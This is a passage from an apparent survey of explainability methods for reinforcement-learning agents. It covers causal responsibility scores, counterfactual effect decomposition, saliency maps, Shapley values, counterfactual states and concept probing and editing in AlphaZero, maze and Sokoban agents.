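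The exact search can take a huge amount of computation. For a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, one term in the worst-case running time is 2⁷⁰. Nashed and colleagues say that real problems take much less than the worst case, but they used another algorithm, Mean RESP, in most of their experiments. Mean RESP skips the layered graph. For each candidate cause, it tries contingencies with no variables, then one, then two. It counts how often changing the candidate changes the action, ignoring contingencies that change the action by themselves. Then it averages over all contingencies of that size, divides by one plus the size, and stops at the first size with a positive score.

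For the robot with the warning sign, the water gets no score without a contingency. With one variable, the contingencies are "sign" and "no sign". Only "no sign" works, so the score is 1/2 divided by 2, or 1/4. The main published version also divides by the number of values the candidate can take, which gives 1/8. These scores are useful for ranking causes, but they are not the degree of responsibility, which was 1/2.

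Even Mean RESP takes exponentially longer as the number of variables grows, so a faster version samples contingencies at random. It never reports a false cause, because a positive score requires an actual example in which the conditions hold. It can miss causes, but the paper's bound on the chance of missing one with a score of ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, or about 6% for a score of 1/4 and 10 samples. In tests on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with up to eight state features, sampling remained fast and accurate as the problem grew.

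In a case study, the team applied Mean RESP to a robot that has to reach one of several goals before it breaks down. When the robot turned left two steps before it would fail, the most important cause was the time left (0.85), followed by the robot's location (0.68) and the type of tile it was on (0.60). The team also varied the reward for a repair. When a repair lost the robot 1 point, two of the goal rewards were causes of the left turn. When a repair earned 2 points, one of them stopped being a cause, because the robot now planned to repair itself repeatedly and would never reach that goal. From this change, a designer could work out that the repair reward was a mistake.

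Different definitions can still produce different explanations. Nashed and colleagues compared the 2001 and 2005 definitions with a method based on Shapley values. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a total among participants by averaging what each one adds over all the orders in which they could join. Across 60 states in each of four environments, the lists of top causes differed by roughly 10–20% on average. There was no correct answer to compare the lists with, so the comparison can't show which method is most accurate.

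The team also ran a study in which 189 participants watched three clips of a simulated car and ranked seven explanations of each by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Participants preferred the causal method's explanations to those of an older method without formal causal analysis, whether they cited state features, rewards or transition probabilities. Explanations that cited features of the current state were the most popular.

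In a second study, 199 people rated explanations after the researchers told them that they were either a passenger or a driver who could take control. The two groups differed reliably only in their ratings of explanations about future states.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Participants said which explanation seemed helpful, but nobody tested whether it helped them predict what the car would do. In the published example, the causal explanation includes three reasons for changing lanes, while an older method's explanation includes only one. Participants may simply have preferred the more complete explanation, although finding the missing reasons is part of the causal method's purpose.

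### Chance and the effect of an action

Nashed and colleagues' method explains why an agent chose an action, but they note that it cannot explain why an action with a random outcome turned out as it did. Explaining that requires answering a counterfactual question about chance, and the two-gripper example showed that the probabilities alone are not enough to answer it.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) settles this by assuming noise monotonicity. The possible outcomes are ranked, for example with "broken" below "intact", and for any fixed state and action, a higher noise value never leads to a lower outcome. Suppose the noise is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the parcel breaks in the left gripper when the noise is below 0.2 and in the right gripper when it is below 0.1. If the parcel broke in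 the left gripper, the noise must have been below 0.2, so the parcel would have broken in the right one with probability 0.5. If the grippers failed independently, that probability would be 0.1.

As with counterfactual stability, data can neither confirm nor refute this assumption, because any Markov decision process fits some model of this type. With more than two outcomes, someone must also choose how to order them, and different orders can give different answers. Triantafyllou and colleagues accept that such assumptions often fail in practice, and suggest that future work could use bounds on the counterfactual probabilities instead.

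They use the assumption to find out how an action affected the outcome when several agents were involved. Their main example is a simulator of sepsis treatment, in which an AI recommends a treatment in each round and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides it. In one run, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the treatment eventually failed. If the clinician had chosen vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82. But that choice would have changed both the patient's condition and what the clinician and the AI did afterwards.

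To separate these effects, the method compares three scenarios:

| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions of clinician and AI | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As they actually were | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would have been after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The increase from 0 to 0.374 is the total agent-specific effect, which comes only from the changed behaviour of the clinician and the AI. The remaining 0.446 comes from the treatment's effect on the patient. In the paper's terms, the total effect is the agent-specific effect minus the "reverse state-specific effect", which is the change from going back from vasopressors to ventilation while keeping the later actions: 0.374 − (−0.446) = 0.82.

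The shares always add up to the total effect because the middle scenario cancels out, but their sizes depend on which change comes first. If we instead started by giving vasopressors and keeping the later actions as they actually were, the patient's share would generally be different. So "54% of the effect came through the patient" is true only for the order that Triantafyllou and colleagues chose.

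They then divide the agents' share of the effect between the clinician and the AI with Shapley values. In the example, the AI's later responses account for about 26.5% of the total effect and the clinician's for about 19%. From this, they suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should bear only the remaining 73.5% of the blame. In a larger test, they found 8,728 alternative actions across 600 failed runs that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The more the simulated clinician trusted the AI, the less of the effect went through the clinician. With complete trust, none of it did, as expected, because a clinician who trusts the AI completely never overrides it.

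For the patient's share, the method scores each later state by how much knowing the chance outcome there would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the example, the patient's state at step 13 gets nearly all of the score, so chance mattered most there. The treatment's effect may have been strongest at a different step, because a step that always passed on the whole effect in the same way would score zero.

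The agents' scores can be misleading too. In a grid world, a language model acted as a planner and told two other agents which objects to deliver. The researchers forced one of these agents to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to the green delivery point. Yet the planner's score was zero, and the whole agent-specific effect went to the agent that carried the object. The method credits an agent only for what its own actions do to the environment while the other agents' actions are held fixed, so an agent that only gives instructions always scores zero, even if the others do exactly what it tells them.

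## Which features of the observation a decision depends on

All these tests change variables that somebody has already named, such as the pill, the floor or the sign. An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives only pixels, so an analyst first has to find out which pixels affect its choices.

### Blurring part of the screen

In the late 2010s, the usual tool for finding these features was the saliency map, a picture that marks the parts of the input to which the agent's output is most sensitive. Early versions calculated how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found such maps hard to interpret, so in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* they blurred a small patch of the screen instead and measured how the agent's output changed.

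To test one point on a frame I, they blended the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + blurred I × M

M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. If the ball is at that point, it smears out, and the agent has less information about where it is. The agents were networks that produce both a policy and an estimate of the state value V, so each point gets two scores:

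policy saliency = ½ × ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

value saliency = ½ × (V(I) − V(I′))²

Here π(I) is the list of raw scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction and laid the results over the frame, with policy saliency in blue and value saliency in red. The two maps often differed. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted an alien while the agent was lining up a shot, and the value map highlighted it once the agent had fired.

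Their best evidence comes from agents with a known flaw. They encoded an expert agent's preferred action in a row of pixels at the top of the screen and trained agents to copy the expert with these hints in view. Control agents got random hints. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but they clearly could by looking at the maps. They also showed 31 students one agent of each type playing Breakout and asked which was more robust. After watching ordinary video, 35.5% picked the control agent, and 58.1% did so after seeing the maps.

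So a saliency map can reveal a shortcut, but it gives less information about the decision itself, because squaring removes the direction of the change. A bright patch could have made the chosen action more or less likely. It could also have had no effect on the probabilities, because if blurring the patch raises all the raw scores equally, the probabilities stay the same but the patch still counts as salient.

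### Testing the stories people told about the maps

The main objection to saliency maps is that researchers have rarely tested the conclusions they drew from them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. All 46 treated a bright region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

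Atrey and her co-authors then tested three hypotheses of this type. They used versions of the Atari games Breakout and Amidar in which they could change the game's state, and the game would redraw the screen to match.

In Breakout, players can dig a tunnel through a wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. The tunnel is often bright on saliency maps, and researchers tested whether this is because the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it has, the brightness should move with the tunnel. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern.

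In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, as if the agent used it to tell where it was in the game. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward to differing degrees but hardly affected the score's saliency. The correlation between the drop in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

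The third hypothesis was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. In ordinary play, the relationship between distance and salience was weak or absent. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, the relationship was practically zero for all five enemies.

None of the three hypotheses held up, but nobody retested the 46 published claims as a set, so this result does not give their failure rate. Some of the results are also less damaging than others. The score experiment partly supports the map, because the score was bright and changing it altered how the agent played. However, the brightness did not predict how much the play would change. In Breakout, the researchers compared one map with another and did not measure where the agent aimed, so the agent may still aim at tunnels where it usually digs them.

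Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them. They also explain why blurring is a poor experiment. Blurring a puddle creates an image that the game, or the robot's camera, would never produce, so the network's response to it may have little to do with how it responds to a dry floor.

### Dividing the credit between features

Changing one feature at a time also fails when either of two features is enough, as with the delivery robot's wet floor and warning sign. Shapley values get round this by testing every combination:

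| Floor | Sign | Q(long) − Q(short) | Takes the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | No | −2 | 0 |
| Wet | No | 4 | 1 |
| Dry | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Wet | Yes | 9 | 1 |

If v stands for the quantity we want to explain, the floor's share is:

½ × [v(wet) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(wet and sign) − v(sign)]

The floor's share of the change in the gap between the Q-values is ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 = 6. The sign's share is 5, and together they make up the full rise from −2 to 9. The floor's share of the change in the choice is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, and the sign's share is the same. The floor therefore matters more to the Q-values, but the two features matter equally to the route because either one alone is enough to change it.

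This is the only division that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total change. Features that always add the same amount get the same share. A feature that never adds anything gets zero. And if we add two quantities together, each feature's shares add up too. (The third condition is necessary, because dividing the total equally among all features would satisfy the other three.)

Shapley values do not show whether changing one feature would change the decision, which a user may need to know. Suppose the long corridor took 10 steps, so that Q(long) was 0. The robot would then take it only if the floor was wet and the sign was up. The shares would be the same as before, 6 and 5 for the gap and ½ each for the choice. But drying the floor would now be enough to change the route, whereas with the 4-step corridor it was not.

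### Behaviour, value and performance

An analyst also has to decide which quantity to divide among the features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, found that earlier researchers had applied standard Shapley software to an agent's policy or value function without working out what the results meant. Beechey and colleagues distinguished both from the agent's performance, the return it actually gets.

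For performance, they consider the return the agent would get if it acted without knowing a feature in this one state and acted normally everywhere else. They assume that an agent that doesn't know a feature acts as the real agent does on average, given the features it still knows.

Suppose the delivery robot's floor is wet on half of all days and there is no sign. A robot that couldn't see the floor would take each corridor half the time. On a wet day, seeing the water then has three different effects:

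| Quantity | Floor unknown | Floor known to be wet | Contribution of seeing the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the long route | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Expected return | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Estimate of the state value | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The value estimate falls because wet days are worse than average (6 against 8 on dry days). The return rises because a robot that sees the water can avoid it. Seeing the water therefore helps the robot, even though it lowers the value estimate by 1.

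Beechey and his co-authors give clearer examples of the same confusion. In one grid world the best move is always north, so knowing the position can't improve the agent's performance, yet the vertical coordinate gets a share of −0.5 in the value estimate for one square. The reverse happens in noughts and crosses, where a perfect agent always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value estimate is always 0 and no square gets a share of it. But the two squares the opponent already holds in a possible winning line matter most to performance, because an agent that couldn't see them might not block the third.

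Knowing more can also reduce performance. In a simulated taxi that has not yet picked up its passenger, the destination gets a negative share because an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location would be more likely to drive to the destination first.

### What it means for a feature to be unknown

All these numbers depend on what replaces a feature when the agent doesn't know it. In the sign example, the replacement was "dry floor, no sign". *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) compares two more general options.

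The conditional option averages over states that the agent visits and that match the known features. The marginal option draws the unknown features independently of the known ones, which can produce combinations that never occur. Beechey et al. mainly use the conditional option because, they argue, a policy's output in an undefined state cannot be interpreted.

In their example of this drawback, a car passes two road signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", and obeys only the directions. Either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the sign, so the conditional option gives each a share of 0.25 in the decision to turn right. The marginal option would give the direction 0.5 and the distance 0.

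Conditional Shapley values measure how much information each feature gives about the action, and a feature can give a lot of information without affecting the action at all. This is a serious problem for causal explanation. In the usual T-shaped mazes of Déletang and colleagues, where floor and pill always match, conditional Shapley values would divide the credit equally between the two features for both agents, so the analyst could not use them to identify which agent follows the floor and which follows the pill. Marginal Shapley values come closer to an intervention, but the analyst has to check that the feature combinations they create make sense.

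The other limit is the amount of computation, since 16 features give 65,536 combinations to evaluate. Beechey and colleagues considered a 16-square version of Minesweeper, with roughly 175,000 states, to be about the practical limit for exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a faster approach, which trains a model on noisy samples to estimate the Shapley values directly.

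For Atari games, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) first uses a network to compress each stack of four screen images into 16 numbers, then divides the credit among those numbers. This makes the calculation feasible, but the 16 numbers need not correspond to anything people can name, such as a ghost or a wall.

### The smallest change that would change the action

A person who wants the robot to take the short corridor doesn't need shares of credit. They need to know what would have to be different. A counterfactual observation is the smallest change to what the agent saw that would have changed its action:

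find s′ with the smallest distance from s, such that policy(s′) = the foil

With a 4-step corridor, changing the decision would take both a dry floor and no sign, while with a 10-step corridor either one would be enough. The counterfactual therefore distinguishes the two cases that have identical Shapley values. Saulières notes that counterfactual explanations remain under-represented in reinforcement learning.

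The smallest change that would alter a decision depends on how we measure distance. If we count changed features, the smallest change for the robot without a sign is a dry floor. If we measure dampness, it is a floor just dry enough to bring the risk of breakage below 1 in 15, which is more precise but harder to picture. If we measure pixels, it may be a faint pattern of noise that people can't see, since such patterns are known to change the output of neural networks. That counterfactual would be true of the network, but the user would learn nothing about floors from it.

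Researchers therefore often use a model that has learned what realistic observations look like. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) start with an agent that already has a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. They add a reverse world model, trained on the agent's recorded experience played backwards, which predicts the previous state from the current state and the action that led to it.

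The user first names the action they expected. The forward model predicts the state that action would have led to, and the reverse model predicts a state that could have come before that one. The user sees this earlier state as a picture of how the world should have looked for the agent to take the expected action.

If both models were perfect, going one step forward and one step back could return the agent's actual state. The picture differs from that state presumably because the reverse model was trained only on the agent's training environment, so it fills in what was usually there. The resulting picture need not be the smallest change.

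The procedure also does not ensure that the agent would choose the expected action in the generated state, and Singh and her co-authors report no test of this. For example, if a delivery robot were trained only in wet weeks, the reverse model would probably generate a state with a wet short corridor, in which the robot would still go the long way.

### The study of 70 people

Singh and her co-authors tested their pictures in a randomised online study, showing them to 37 of the 70 participants. Participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game whose invented recipes could include lava. The researchers had deliberately trained the agents in a kitchen that never changed, then moved, blocked or removed something in it.

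Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. For the treatment group, each snapshot appeared next to a generated picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then had to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers did | Correct with pictures | Correct without pictures |
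|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The results supported all four hypotheses. The treatment group was significantly better at recognising the causes of failure in every scenario (p < 0.006). It was also more satisfied with the explanations (p ≈ 0.004), trusted the agent more (p ≈ 0.03) and reported less mental effort (p ≈ 0.0001). The groups took about the same time, 3.55 minutes per scenario with pictures and 3.68 without.

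The effect on accuracy is large, but the task suited the pictures. Participants had to work out what someone had changed in the kitchen, and only the treatment group had something like a picture of the unchanged kitchen to compare against. An ordinary photograph from training might have helped just as much. A control group with such photographs would have shown whether the reverse model adds anything.

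The study also didn't ask people to predict what the agent would do next or to change the kitchen so that the agent succeeded, although Singh and her co-authors hope the pictures will help with the second. The rise in trust may not be good, since the agents were designed to be brittle and had just failed four times.

### States that could never occur

A search for the smallest change can end in a state that makes no sense, such as a game screen with the ball inside a brick or a robot in both corridors at once. The network still produces an action for such a state, but it never had to learn a sensible one, and nobody can act on the resulting advice. Qian and colleagues warn that simply masking features causes the same problem in Shapley calculations.

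Allowing only states the agent has already met would be the wrong solution. The mismatched mazes of Déletang and colleagues revealed the first agent's shortcut, and they never appeared in its training. A pill at the wrong end of a maze is unfamiliar but possible, whereas a ball inside a brick is impossible. The reverse world model tends to exclude both because it draws on familiar states, so it may leave out the unusual cases in which a shortcut fails.

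Changing the world and letting the agent observe the result avoids impossible inputs. Atrey and her co-authors did this by altering the game instead of its pixels. For the delivery robot, it means mopping the floor instead of editing the camera image. Mopping also matters in practice, because if an engineer only makes the floor sensor read "dry", the robot will take the short corridor as the counterfactual predicts, but the floor will still be wet and one parcel in five will still break.

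However, real changes can cause other, unwanted changes. A cleaner who mops up the water in the corridor may put up a warning sign while the floor dries, and the robot would then stay on the long route because of the sign. An analyst who didn't notice the sign would wrongly conclude that the water had never mattered.

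## Concepts the agent has learned

Tests that change an agent's environment, such as mopping a floor or moving a pill, show what the agent responds to, but not what it computes before it acts. A chess network, for example, receives the positions of the pieces but no input for "king safety". If it has learned to compute something like king safety, an explanation of its moves could use that term. A concept here is a property that people can name and that the agent either represents internally or receives from its designers.

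An explanation that cites a learned concept can involve three claims, which need different evidence:

- An analyst can decode the concept, i.e. work out from the network's internal activity whether it applies.
- The network uses the concept, meaning that the activity carrying it affects the action.
- Changing the concept changes the action in the way its meaning predicts. Switching "wet" to "dry" inside the delivery robot should send it down the short corridor, not make it stop or spin.

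### What a probe can and cannot show

The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe, a very small model that reads a concept from a network's activity. The analyst runs the network on many inputs, records the activations z each time, labels each input with the concept, and fits a weight for every activation:

P(concept applies) = σ(w · z + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Analysts keep probes simple because a large probe might compute the concept itself from activity that contains only the information needed to derive it.

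Suppose the delivery robot has a camera and a policy network. Unit 1 of the network is 1 when the short corridor is wet and 0 when it is dry. Unit 2 is 1 when the lobby lights are on, and the caretaker turns them on only on rainy days. The robot takes the long corridor if unit 1 is above 0.6. The two units have the same value in every recording, so a probe that relied on unit 2 alone would decode "wet" perfectly, even though unit 2 has no effect on the route.

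A probe that weights both units equally would be just as accurate:

score = unit 1 + unit 2 − 1 (wet if positive)

We can test this probe by editing the network on a dry day, when both units are 0. Raising unit 1 by 0.8 makes the robot take the long way. An edit of the same length in the probe's direction raises each unit by only 0.57. The score is then 0.13, so the probe classifies the day as wet, but unit 1 is still below 0.6 and the robot takes the short corridor. So a failed edit doesn't prove that a network makes no use of a concept either, because the probe may have put half its weight on a unit that doesn't affect the route.

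### Human concepts in AlphaZero

The best-known probing study is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, and it learned only from games against itself. Its network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead, but the study examined the network without the search.

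They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores a position on threats, mobility, king safety and so on. They added 116 of their own, such as forks and pins. Using positions from 100,000 recorded human games, they fitted a probe for each concept, at every layer and at many points in training. A layer has 16,384 activations, so they penalised large weights to make the probe rely on only a few of them:

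minimise: average of (w · z + b − c)² + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

Here c is the concept's true value and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They scored these probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average.

A high probe score alone would mean little, because every one of these concepts can be computed from the board position. The network can only put information already on the board into a form that a simple probe can read. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw board as a control, and tried to predict random numbers from the activations.

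Many concepts were much easier to read from the network than from the board. Predictions of Stockfish's total score were poor early on, began to improve after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at around 128,000, out of a million. From 64,000 steps onwards, their r² was above 0.75 after the tenth layer. Predictions of many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing fast. A second training run gave very similar results.

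Some concepts, such as threats, were easiest to decode from an early layer and much harder to decode from later ones, so an analyst who probes only the last layer can miss them. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts for intermediate calculations and then discards them or stores them in a more complicated form. This is plausible, but being able to decode a concept from a layer does not show that the network uses it.

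The probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its scoring function doesn't have to anticipate the next capture, but AlphaZero's network has to look ahead a little. The network seems to have learned something close to Stockfish's score, so an explanation in Stockfish's terms would be slightly wrong in these positions.

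McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and explain why causation is hard to test in chess. When a queen can't move without exposing its king to check, for example, an analyst can't change whether the opponent can capture that queen without changing something else about the position. Editing the activations avoids this problem, but like an impossible game screen, it may put the network into a condition that never arises in play.

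### Concepts that people didn't have

Probes can find only the concepts somebody thought to test for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) extracts concepts without specifying them in advance. It looks for directions in the network's activity that separate the line of play AlphaZero preferred from the lines it rejected. It then keeps the directions that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

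Four chess grandmasters took part in a test of whether people could learn these concepts. Each tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concept. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

This result is striking at this level of chess, and it suggests that the extracted directions are more than noise. It is weaker evidence of what the grandmasters learned, because they saw moves rather than definitions, and four players are too few to distinguish learning a specific concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. Successful teaching also does not show that a concept caused AlphaZero to choose a particular move. Testing that requires changing the concept inside the network and checking whether the chosen move changes.

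### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) did this with an agent that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

About halfway through the agent's network, the activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By looking at pictures of this activity, the researchers found 11 channels that were active wherever the cheese was. At this point, they had shown only that they could decode the cheese's location from the network's activity.

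To test whether the network uses those 11 channels, they ran it on one maze while replacing the channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. If the channels matter because they carry the cheese's location, the swap should have an effect mainly when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. They checked this in 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. The agent's most likely action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they were the same.

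In many mazes the agent would take the same step for either location, so the 40% should not be judged against a maximum of 100%. The 11% is more of a problem for the simple explanation, because the channels must also affect the action through something other than the cheese. One advantage of this test is that the replacement activity comes from a real run, so each channel has values it could normally have, although their combination with the rest of the network may be new.

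Mini and colleagues then changed the location by hand. They set just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, in one of the 11 channels, to a large positive value. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is good evidence for the third claim, because an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to send the agent to the specific destination that "the cheese is here" predicts.

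Editing the channels gave only partial control over where the agent went. The researchers measured this control as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct path to a target square, so that long paths wouldn't score lower because of their length. Averaged over the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also represent its location. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner. "It went there because it represented cheese there" is a fair explanation of many of the redirected runs, but it doesn't fully explain how the agent chooses a destination.

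### Changing a Sokoban agent's plan

A plan is harder to study than something the agent can see, such as cheese, because it concerns moves the agent hasn't made yet. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their agent has no built-in model of what its actions will do. It has three layers, which it runs three times before every move, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board.

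Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of two concepts for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers labelled each position after watching the rest of the episode.

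A probe for one square uses only the 32 numbers stored at that square. Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. The probes were therefore scored with macro F1, which averages a separate score for each of the five values. In all three layers, probes on the network's activity did far better than probes on the raw board. Giving a probe the eight neighbouring squares as well made little difference, which suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at that square.

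The agent's plans also improved with extra computation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. During training, the agent began to solve more puzzles when given these extra steps at about the same time as its plans became easy to decode.

All of this still fits a network that stores predictions of its own moves without consulting them. So the team changed the plan. Every value of a concept has its own weight vector in the probe, and they added that vector to the 32 numbers at the relevant square:

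new activity at the square = old activity + w(value)

The researchers built 400 puzzles, each with a short and a long route to the solution. In 200 of them, the routes differed in how the agent could walk to the boxes, and in the other 200, in how it could push the last box. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

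| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same edit, random vectors | Box goes the long way | Same edit, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, but their results varied widely. For walking in layer 3, they succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points over five sets of vectors, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the puzzles. Perhaps almost any strong disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it, and these puzzles offer only one other good route. The walking results are therefore less impressive than the 98.8% success rate suggests, although the probe's vectors worked far more reliably than random ones. The clearest evidence is for boxes in layer 3, where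 the probe's vectors succeeded 80.6% of the time and random vectors almost never did.

### Reading the plan without a probe

A probe may mix the activity that matters with activity that only accompanies it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that this had happened in Sokoban. They examined each of the 96 channels in a network of the same type by hand and classified 59 as path channels. A box-movement channel for "right", for instance, is active on the squares from which a box will later move right. They couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the other channels.

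They tested the classification by repeatedly erasing what a channel carried over from the previous step while letting it respond to the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of that gap comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing 37 random path channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

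This shows that the network uses the path channels. To test their meaning, the researchers edited the channels according to their labels in 10,000 situations and counted how often they could make the agent take a different action of their choice:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Two groups of next-action channels | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
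| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The top row is the least interesting because its channels hold the move the agent is about to make, just before the output. The channels' advantage over the probe is small for boxes and large for the agent's own movement. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this advantage to the probes putting some of their weight on channels that are only correlated with the plan. The agent-movement channels themselves score fairly low because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included cases in which it was.

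The 20.7% is compatible with the success rates of over 90% that Bush and colleagues reported for walking. They edited whole routes, step after step, in puzzles designed to have a good alternative, whereas this test asked for a different action in ordinary situations. An intervention's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how easily the agent could be made to act differently.

With individual channels identified, the researchers could read parts of the planning procedure from the network's weights. The first stage of the network starts short stretches of path at the boxes and the targets. Other weights extend each stretch by a few squares per pass, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Walls produce negative activity, which travels back along a stretch and erases it, leaving room for another route. If two routes compete for a box, the more active one suppresses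 the other. In a puzzle with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression.

Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Four other networks, trained separately, had the same main parts.

The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the two ends of that path generally meet first, after which the path suppresses the other one. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer route. The activity of a path doesn't reflect its length, so it would be wrong to say that the agent compares the lengths of the routes, even though it loses 0.1 points per step. That penalty may well explain why training produced such a network, but the network doesn't add up steps when it chooses.

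Getting such detail takes a lot of work. It is easier in Sokoban than in other settings, such as language models or robot controllers, because the Sokoban network has the same layout as the board, so an analyst can see a plan by looking at a grid of activity.

### Building the concepts in

Designers can build an agent that has to use named concepts, instead of searching for concepts in a network after training. Saulières calls an explanation intrinsic if the policy is interpretable by design, and post hoc if somebody produces it after training. In a concept bottleneck, one part of the agent turns the observation into a list of named concepts, and a second part uses only that list to choose the action. The delivery robot's list might be "floor wet: yes, parcel breakable: yes".

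*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) says that in most such systems, including its own, experts choose the concepts in advance. It also describes several extensions of the basic idea. Concept Bottleneck Policies (Grupen and others) apply it to several agents acting together. Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (Delfosse and colleagues) also use relations between objects, such as the distance between a ball and a paddle.

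In the video game Pong, Delfosse and colleagues' agent positioned its paddle by looking at the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works in the ordinary game because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its paddle shows roughly where the ball is, but it would fail against an opponent that moved differently. The designers could never have discovered this from the agent's good scores. Because the concepts were listed by name, they could see the dependence and remove the opponent's position from the list. A saliency map might have shown a bright patch on the opponent's paddle, but Atrey and her co-authors found that it is easy to invent a wrong explanation for such a patch.

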